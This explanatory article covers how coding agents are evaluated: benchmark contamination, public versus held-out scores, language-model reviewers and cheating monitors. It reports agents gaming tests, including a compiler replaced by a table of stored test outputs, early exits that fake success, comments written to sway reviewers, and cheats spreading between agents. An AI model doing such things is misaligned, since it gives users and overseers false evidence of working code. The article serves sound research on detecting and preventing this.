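OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. On 8 July it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. By then the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI named no successor but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

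Both sets are still in use. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published SWE-bench scores with footnotes acknowledging signs of memorisation. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes review results, hidden requirements in the tests, precautions against leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily calculate that second score for Pro, because OpenAI hasn't released its verdicts on individual tasks.

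Some fixes change the benchmarks themselves. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later version history from its task environments, and Poolside has worked with Scale AI, the creator of SWE-bench Pro, on the same problem in that benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own systems.

The faults matter less when comparing versions of a single agent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. If all the versions use the same language model, they have memorized roughly the same fixes, and an impossible task lowers every version's score. Thin tests and access to the answers are more dangerous, because a version can get better at exploiting them. A researcher who seals the environment and strengthens the tests can still learn from either set which version is better, but should put little weight on the absolute score.

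Top scores on newer benchmarks are further from the maximum. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% in October, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The benchmark also grades whether a project's maintainers would want to merge the code, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

### The test suite behind the Bun rewrite

A test suite can be a much better evaluator when it covers a whole program and the desired behaviour is already known. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript and TypeScript code. In May 2026, its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

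Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions. The tests were in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and Sumner could use the same suite for the new version. One of the last stages of the work was a loop that ran until every test passed.

This avoided several of SWE-bench's problems. The agents could read the old source code, so they didn't have to guess a function's name or the wording of a message. The old code also showed what Bun should do in cases that no test covered, so gaps in the tests did less harm. The agents translated it file by file and kept its structure, whereas GenProg had searched for any change that would pass the tests.

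Even so, Sumner didn't trust the tests alone. They had already missed many memory errors in the Zig version, which was the main reason for the rewrite. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before a program can run, so it could catch some of what the tests missed. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same block of memory twice.

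Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, has used the Rust version in its Claude Code tool since 17 June. Sumner writes that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it contained the new version. A month of ordinary use by so many people would probably have exposed any common failure, but rare memory errors can take much longer to appear.

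## Public and held-out scores: how the gap grows with optimisation

Researchers can measure how much harm a benchmark's faults do over a long search by letting an agent optimise one score and grading the same code with a second score that the agent never sees. Four researchers at Weco AI did this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper. They reprinted it in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), their later study of much larger programs.

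### Two scores for the same code

At each step, the agent edits the code, runs the public evaluation and decides which version to build on. Zhao and colleagues tested the agent with three language models and in five set-ups, four of which added some self-criticism. They ran every combination three times on each of 53 tasks, making 2,385 searches of 100 steps each.

Forty-three of the tasks came from KernelBench. The public score was the speedup of the new kernel on its own. For the held-out score, the researchers inserted the kernel into programs that train complete AI models and measured whether the training ran faster.

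The other ten came from ALE-Bench, which Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) built from 40 problems from contests run by the company AtCoder. Nobody knows the best possible answer to these problems, so a program earns a score instead of a pass or fail. In one, the program must choose a fixed number of delivery orders from a large set on a grid and plan a route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. Shorter routes score better, and the program has two seconds for each input. In the Weco experiment, the public score came from a small set of inputs and the held-out score from the full hidden set.

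Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the public score had improved but the held-out score hadn't. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. Without self-criticism, the rates were:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

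The models rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks, so neither column reliably shows which model is more honest. The ALE-Bench rates also have a reported uncertainty of up to 19 points.

### Why ordinary overfitting counts

This definition of reward hacking depends only on the two scores, so it includes ordinary overfitting. For ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues explicitly define hacking as overfitting the public inputs. For example, an agent might adjust a delivery program's settings until they suit the public maps but not others, which most programmers wouldn't call cheating.

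The two can arguably be grouped together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models exploit learned scores, treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Users of the code also care mainly about whether the gain is real. But the 46.8% shouldn't be read as the rate at which agents cheated.

The KernelBench figure can include innocent failures too. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, a kernel that makes it twice as fast cuts training time by only 0.5%, and a small timing error could hide the gain. A kernel also counts as a hack if it fails during training, perhaps because it can't calculate gradients. That failure could be a shortcut or a misunderstanding, depending on what information the agent had about how people would use the kernel.

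### From 10 steps to 100

On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved only on the public score rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps, after which the search increasingly selects exploits.

The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one: the proportion of public gains that are false stays the same, and more tasks show gains as the search continues. Suppose three quarters of public gains are false at every stage. If 35% of tasks have a public gain by step 10 and 77% have one by step 100, the share of all tasks with a false gain rises from 26% to 58%. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to report what share of the new gains was false at each stage.

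It is also unclear how the 57.8% relates to the overall 73.8% rate, since every search lasted 100 steps. In one place, the paper describes the growing figure as the difference between public and held-out success rates, so the two numbers probably come from different counts.

### Asking the agent to criticise itself

Four of the set-ups tried a remedy called retrospection, which left the evaluator unchanged. The agent's language model read the history of the search, including the code changes and scores, and assessed whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, later prompts included a warning.

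| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench hacking | ALE-Bench hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A false gain first appears as a new best score, so it makes sense to review each new best. Such reviews cut hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. This may be because a kernel exploit is often visible in the code, whereas a program that overfits ten maps can look reasonable.

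The results for random reviews are harder to explain. It would be strange if reviewing 15% of steps helped a lot while reviewing 10% or 20% didn't help at all. The drop is much larger than the uncertainty in the baseline rates, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that setting.

### A score made of quality and error

A search can widen the gap even if no candidate cheats. Suppose that a candidate's public score is

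$$U = V + E,$$

where $V$ is its true quality and $E$ is the evaluator's error, both measured relative to the average candidate. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\text{expected } V \text{ given } U=u \;=\; u \times \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)}.$$

The formula divides a candidate's lead over the mean score between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a candidate that scores 10 points above the mean is expected to be 5 points better than the mean.

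Here is what happens if $V$ and $E$ both have a standard deviation of 3 points and the search keeps the top scorer:

| Candidates tried | Average top score | Its true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Searching longer is still worthwhile here because the true quality keeps rising. But the gap grows just as fast, so a team that looks only at the public score will think it has made twice as much progress as it has.

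The ratio usually gets worse as the easy improvements run out, because the candidates then differ less in true quality while the evaluator's errors stay the same size. If the standard deviation of $V$ falls to 1 and that of $E$ stays at 3, only a tenth of a candidate's lead is real.

In this model, true quality never falls as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality did fall when language models were optimised hard against a learned score. The paper concluded that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other process was also at work.

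### Rare errors that are very large

The model predicts much worse results if errors can be huge. Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a top scorer usually combines good quality with moderate luck. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly. If the errors have heavy tails and true quality doesn't, the top scorer is probably an ordinary candidate with an enormous error.

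*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true quality plus an error, and considers the candidates that score above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of these candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises without limit, so selection achieves nothing. If the error instead has light enough tails, as a normal distribution does, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

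Loopholes in an evaluator can produce errors of this kind. Suppose the score is exact for most candidates, whose true quality again has a standard deviation of 3 points. But one candidate in 200 contains a loophole worth somewhere between 100 and 1,000 points. Any such candidate beats all the honest ones, and its own quality is average. The expected quality of the winner is then:

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one has a loophole | Expected quality of the winner |
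|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4.4 |
| 30 | 14% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 39% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

A short search is therefore better than a long one, even though the public score always rises as the search continues. The KernelBench kernel that recorded a 374x speedup by skipping the work is one example of a high score without a real improvement. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes another. The researchers were evolving a rule for choosing which parts of a language model's stored context to keep. One edit removed the few characters that limited how many parts the program returned, so it kept everything. The evaluator ranked this program first because it didn't check the length of the output.

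The model's main weakness is its assumption that error and quality are independent. In a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier account of the same theorem, one critic objected that a proxy's errors are unlike random noise, because a proxy usually works well in familiar cases and fails in unfamiliar ones. An optimiser tends to move into unfamiliar cases.

Even when an evaluator's errors are light-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring candidates may not find good ones if the errors depend on true quality. If an evaluator measures excellent candidates exactly but makes sizeable, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, very high scores will come mostly from mediocre candidates, because a large error is more common than real quality of the same size. Improving the evaluator only for the best candidates can therefore make selection worse.

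### Why rerunning a flawed test doesn't help

The error $E$ has one part that changes from run to run, like timing noise, and another that stays the same, like the error from a missing test. Averaging several runs shrinks only the first. If $V$ and both parts of the error have equal variances, a third of a candidate's lead is real after one run. Averaging ten runs per candidate raises this to 48%, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 50%.

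More attempts can even make the overall result worse if accepting a wrong program does harm. Stroebl and colleagues studied models that keep writing short Python functions until one passes the unit tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong programs accepted on later attempts outweighed the benefit of the extra correct ones.

Adjusting scores after the fact has a similar limit, because it cannot remove a false winner unless it changes the order of the candidates. The self-improving agent AIDE² wrote itself a rule to avoid lucky winners by penalising candidates far from the median of the top group. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished searches and found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order.

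### Visible and hidden tests on larger programs

*SpecBench* tests whether the gap also appears when an agent writes a whole system. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, while the hidden tests combine those features as a user of the finished program would. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query.

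Zhao and colleagues measured the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The fit accounts for only 21% of the variation, so size alone is a poor predictor of an individual run's gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and extra search didn't reliably close them.

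The most extreme case was a C compiler. One candidate, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new program looked up each test and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

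Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

The gap can arise without gaming, so it seems too broad to call all of it reward hacking, as Zhao and colleagues do on the grounds that the hidden tests add no new requirements. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 90% of the time and a test that needs three passes 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points. A compiler that Claude wrote under human guidance had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. That looks more like an oversight than a hack, though it is a real defect that hidden tests should expose.

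When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The researchers think such tests help an agent that lacked only the right feedback, but can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to implement.

### Learning a test's gaps before exploiting them

The search agents above use a fixed language model. If developers instead train a model against a flawed test, the model can learn where the flaws are. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained several small open-weight models on contest problems, rewarding them for passing incomplete tests with three known loopholes. One loophole was to return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The researchers also ran a complete set of tests, whose results didn't affect the reward.

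In their main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. At regular intervals, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked about them:

| Training step | What the model had started to do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judge whether a solution was correct |
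| 47 | Predict whether the flawed test would accept it |
| 103 | Explain how to exploit the difference |
| 164 | Hack in at least 25% of its own solutions |

The exact lead times depend on where the researchers set the threshold for each skill, so their forecasts are better evidence that the answers give early warning. Versions of the model that hacked on fewer than 5% of problems but scored high on the questions were hacking on 37% of problems 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked on 15–30% of problems but scored low reached only 25%.

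About a third of the exploit knowledge in the model's answers to direct questions was missing from its written reasoning, so a developer who read only the logs would have underestimated that knowledge.

Repairing the test quickly reduced hacking, but the model still knew about the flaw. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests around step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the model's answers to the questions barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed test, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A team that has repaired an evaluator should therefore be careful about training the same model on an older, flawed one. The experiment covered only loopholes the researchers had planted, and larger models may learn in a different order.

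### Hidden tests, rotation and stopping rules

A long search doesn't have to end in decline. Earlier studies of agents that build machine-learning models had found that performance on unseen data peaked early and then got worse. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *AIRA2* with agents that chose their own test data and reported their own scores. They then fixed the data in advance and ran the evaluation where the agent couldn't reach it. The agent trained its models on 80% of the data, a hidden 10% guided the search, and another hidden 10% determined the final choice. On 30 machine-learning competitions, the agent's average percentile among the entrants was:

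| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Reusing the search data to make the final choice made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky data splits and evaluation bugs caused the earlier decline, although they expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computation. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) also found no sign of overfitting on held-out data, even as one agent grew from 72 lines of code to 1,489. Each change to the agent addressed a general type of failure, which probably helped the improvements carry over to the held-out data.

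Hidden tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the visible ones, as in *SpecBench*. Hidden tests of the same kind can reveal that a program has memorised particular inputs, but they miss the same kinds of errors as the visible tests.

Rotation means replacing the test inputs during the search so the agent can't adapt to a fixed set. ALE-Bench makes this easy because each problem comes with a program that generates new inputs. The evaluator should run the parent and child on the same new inputs. Rotation won't add inputs that the generator never produces, such as negative numbers for KernelBench's ReLU problem.

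Because AIDE² had used its private scores to choose among 99 proposed versions of itself, Srikanth and colleagues retested the winner on four benchmarks not used in the search. It matched or beat the company's human-designed agent on all four.

Stopping rules limit how long the search has to find a loophole. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that under some heavy-tailed errors the score can become negatively correlated with the goal, so stopping may be critical. Late steps may also add little. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during 118 of 121 searches.

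*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) tests a rule that detects when meaningful improvement has ended. On three benchmarks, the rule saved between 48% and 92% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with no clear loss on unseen tests. On one of these benchmarks, it stopped the search at round 8, estimated that meaningful improvement had ended at round 2, and returned the version from round 1. Continuing the search would have produced a worse version.

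A simpler rule is to check a held-out score every few rounds and stop optimising when it no longer rises, even if the public score is still rising. The team should then keep the version with the best held-out score and grade it on a third set of tests.

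## Language-model reviewers: judging what tests do not check

A held-out test checks a program's output, so two programs with the same output get the same score, even if one is clear and the other is impossible to maintain safely. A language-model reviewer reads the candidate's code, or the record of the agent's work, and returns a verdict or a grade. AlphaEvolve users can add such grades for traits like simplicity.

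A reviewer can check whether code is readable, does what the user asked, changes things the user didn't mention, or shows signs of cheating. It can also catch plain mistakes. The wrong `median` function in the SWE-bench example passed both its tests, but a careful reader would spot the error.

Language-model reviews are less reliable than tests. A model may give different verdicts on the same code, and different models miss some of the same faults, as Iyengar found. The reviewer also reads the code's comments, so an agent can write comments that argue for acceptance.

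### Patches that maintainers would turn down

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much the tests leave out. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

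Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

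The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. At any plausible baseline, therefore, the tests overstate how many patches are ready to merge.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests can't easily measure. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

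METR's result is a good argument for a review stage, but the reviewers were people who knew the projects well, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could do their job.

### Reviewing last, and by veto

The review usually comes after the tests. The evaluator in the earlier example accepted 68 of 1,000 proposals, and 19 of those 68 were good. If a reviewer then accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, about 17 good changes and 10 bad ones remain, which raises the good share from 28% to 64%. Reviewing before testing would leave the same changes, but the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 proposals instead of 68.

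Running the tests before the model's review makes sense if the tests take less computing than the review. When a full test takes 100 hours of computing, it makes sense to have a model look for obvious cheating first.

The designer also has to decide whether the review can only reject candidates (a veto) or whether its grade counts towards the score. Suppose the score is the average of the share of tests passed and the reviewer's grade out of ten. A program that passes every test and gets a 6 scores 0.80. One that fails a tenth of the tests but gets a 9 scores 0.90, so the loop selects the program that fails more tests.

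A search rewarded for high review scores will also tend to find code that scores higher without being better. *The Verification Horizon* reports this problem in models trained to build web pages. When the judge graded source code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their grades. When the judge instead graded recordings of a program clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page, the code did not grow this way, and the models did better on the test tasks.

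When the reviewer has only a veto, a candidate gains nothing by exceeding the standard for acceptance. However, a cheat can still get through on repeated attempts. If the reviewer wrongly accepts a particular cheat 5% of the time, and each verdict is independent, 14 submissions give the cheat a better than even chance of being accepted at least once. The loop should therefore limit resubmissions and reuse the first verdict when the code is unchanged.

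A veto also discards a good candidate whenever the reviewer wrongly rejects it, so I would reserve it for serious faults such as cheating or large unrequested changes. Readability is a matter of degree, and a loop can use it to choose between candidates with equal test scores.

### Three ways to detect a cheat

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared language-model judges with two simpler ways of detecting reward hacking. For each of 154 hard contest problems, agents received a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, test cases and the program that runs them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder, so they could copy expected answers into their code or weaken the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

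The study used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People then checked the submissions that any method had flagged.

| Method | What it flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests: 7 hacks, 3 partial shortcuts and 4 honest attempts | Some hacks and shortcuts passed the held-out tests too |
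| Detection of edited or deleted test files | 6 Gemini submissions | All 6 solutions were correct |
| GPT-5 as judge | All but 2 of about a dozen hacks by Codex and Claude Code | 3 false alarms in 308 submissions |

The partial shortcuts are the best argument for reading the code. One Claude Code program solved the problem properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess that most large cases had that answer. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and held-out test because the test cases were poorly distributed. More tests of the same kind might also have missed these shortcuts, which are obvious in the code.

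Both of GPT-5's misses were on problems with a wrong expected answer. The judge saw the problem and the final code but not the tests, so code an agent had deliberately written to reproduce the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. Giving the judge the test cases would probably have helped.

These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy. Nobody checked most of the submissions that no method had flagged, so there may have been more hacks. Contest programs are also short, which may make them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench tasks. They also note that, on longer tasks, METR's judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5. With those error rates, a judge would flag about 15 of the hacks and 35 honest runs, so about 70% of the flagged runs would be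 honest. In that setting, a second check of flagged runs would be better than an automatic veto.

### What a pass does to the reviewer

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on teams that included an agent trained to cheat. They rewarded small open-weight models for passing a weak evaluator, and the models learned tricks such as ending the test program early with a code that means success. One of these models then wrote plans for other models to implement, and a separate reviewer accepted or rejected the finished code.

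The reviewers blocked most hacks, but when Hu and colleagues told them that the code had passed the weak evaluator, most reviewers accepted more hacks. A pass can be useful evidence if some candidates have failed. In a pipeline that sends only passing code to the reviewer, the result can't help the reviewer tell good code from bad, so it is better left out of the prompt.

Even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues also asked the coding models to review their own work. This reduced cheating in every model they tested, but most still produced some hacks.

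In another experiment, each agent in a chain saw passing code from the agent before it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on hard tasks, comments that justified the early exit became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Hu and colleagues then gave other models code from late in such a chain, and many copied the trick more readily than when they saw code from the original cheating model. In episodes where its first attempt had failed, Qwen3-235B adopted the trick 83% of the time with the later code and 16% with the original. The later code came from a stronger model and may have been more convincing for other reasons, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

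These experiments measured persuasion of coding agents, not reviewers, but a reviewer reads the same comments. One precaution would be to remove the comments before checking for cheating and restore them when judging readability.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees $k$ earlier submissions, copies a cheat with probability $\theta$ if exactly one of them contains it, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability $u$. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing submissions is multiplied at each step by

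$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

If $k$ is 5 and $\theta$ is 0.1, $R$ is 0.625 on tasks that agents solve 80% of the time, so the cheat dies out. On tasks they solve only 25% of the time, $R$ is 2 and the cheat's share doubles at each step, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

A reviewer that accepts a fraction $f$ of the cheats and $t$ of the honest solutions changes the multiplier from $R$ to $Rf/t$. With $R$ at 2, the reviewer must accept cheats less than half as often as honest solutions to stop the spread. One that accepts 20% of cheats and 90% of honest solutions reduces the multiplier to 0.44. A fairly inaccurate reviewer can therefore contain a cheat if later agents see only the code it accepted.

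### Rejected cheats in a shared record

The last condition matters because agents may copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with problems from ImpossibleBench, in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. Vaid told agents not to write special code for the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

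In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The "accepted" label accounted for part of this effect. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

An automatic test assigned the labels in most of the experiments. When a language model assigned them instead, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The 172 agents that then saw a cheat nearly always saw it labeled "rejected", but 59 of them still cheated.

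That 34% is hard to interpret because the experiment lacked a comparison group that saw no cheat. In other experiments, the same model cheated 6% of the time with an empty record, but 44% of the time if the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. So the rejected cheats may have caused much of the cheating or very little. In the experiments that changed only the label, most agents still copied a rejected cheat, which is better evidence that rejection offers incomplete protection.

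A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Removing it from the shared record might therefore work better than labelling it, but Vaid leaves this for future research. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning.

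Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of the tricks up to 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt. A team should therefore test the model it plans to use.

### Cheap, faithful and hard to fool

*The Verification Horizon* argues that most evaluators meet only two of the Qwen Team's three criteria. Tests capture too little of the user's intention, model judges are too easy to game, and human experts cost too much.

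In METR's study, half of the patches that passed the tests weren't ready to merge. Tests can also be easy to game, as BenchJack's attacks on SWE-bench showed.

Experts are also less consistent than the argument implies. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had already merged. An evaluator trained to agree with a single expert would learn that person's preferences along with the project's needs.

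The claim about model judges fits the web-page experiment, but whether it holds depends on what the judge can observe. The judge that watched a page in use was harder to fool than the one that read its source code. EvilGenie's judges did well partly because no agent had trained against them or received their verdicts.

A model judge can also agree with people on overall rankings but judge individual cases poorly. In *The Verification Horizon*, model judges ranked eight web-page builders in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34–41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties probably counted as a separate outcome, which would make 33% the rate for random guessing. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two agents over hundreds of tasks, but a loop that uses it to choose between two candidates will often choose the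 wrong one.

The Qwen researchers also tried reviewing how an agent had worked. During training, a monitor checked each run's commands, network access and file edits for signs of cheating, such as opening the published fix. Runs that matched a known cheating pattern earned less reward. Another model regularly searched recent runs for new patterns and added them to the list.

| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
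|---|---|---|
| Passed with no sign of cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with signs of cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A team that looked only at the total would have thought the monitor made the model worse. The rise in clean passes suggests the model learned to solve more tasks itself. However, the same monitor penalised cheats and counted them, so any cheat it missed would have counted as a clean pass. An independent reviewer, or a test in a sealed environment, would give a more reliable figure.

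*The Verification Horizon* concludes from results like these that evaluators must keep changing as agents improve. Extending the list of tricks is a sensible way to do this, but the experiment compared training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. A model can also write new tests instead of giving verdicts, which makes its judgement easier to check and repeat.

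### Judging research proposals

Some work has no tests, so the review is the only evaluator. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied an extreme case by asking language models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so an answer counted as correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference.

Even experts struggled to agree on which proposals were better. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgements and a clear difference in score, and estimate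 that another expert would agree on 77% of them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's lead could also be luck, because if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. But its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real skill.

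Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability the models gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the question was removed, their accuracy on pairs of proposals prompted by the same question rose by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

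Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents, but they scored near chance as judges. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so this benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

Models do much better when research produces a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, though the uncertainty range runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. Models in TasteVal could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas models in TASTE must give a verdict before anyone has run an experiment.

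## Veritas: agents that write the evaluator

An improvement loop can only use tasks that have an evaluator, and most tasks people give to agents don't have one. If a company asks an agent to rebook a passenger or reconcile two sets of accounts, there is usually no test for the result. Writing one by hand is slow. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups that build training tasks, and several said a task and its evaluator usually cost $200 to $2,000. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. One founder said checking an evaluator against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

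The obvious shortcut is to ask a coding agent to write the evaluator. In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues presented Veritas, a tool designed for this.

### Why an evaluator is harder to write than a solution

An agent needs only one way to solve a task, but an evaluator has to accept every correct attempt and reject every wrong one. Its author also has nothing to test it on, because the attempts it will judge don't exist yet. The author can explore the whole environment while writing, but the evaluator may later have access only to the files an attempt left behind. The task description usually leaves out some rules, such as the requirement that the agent get a customer's confirmation before issuing a refund.

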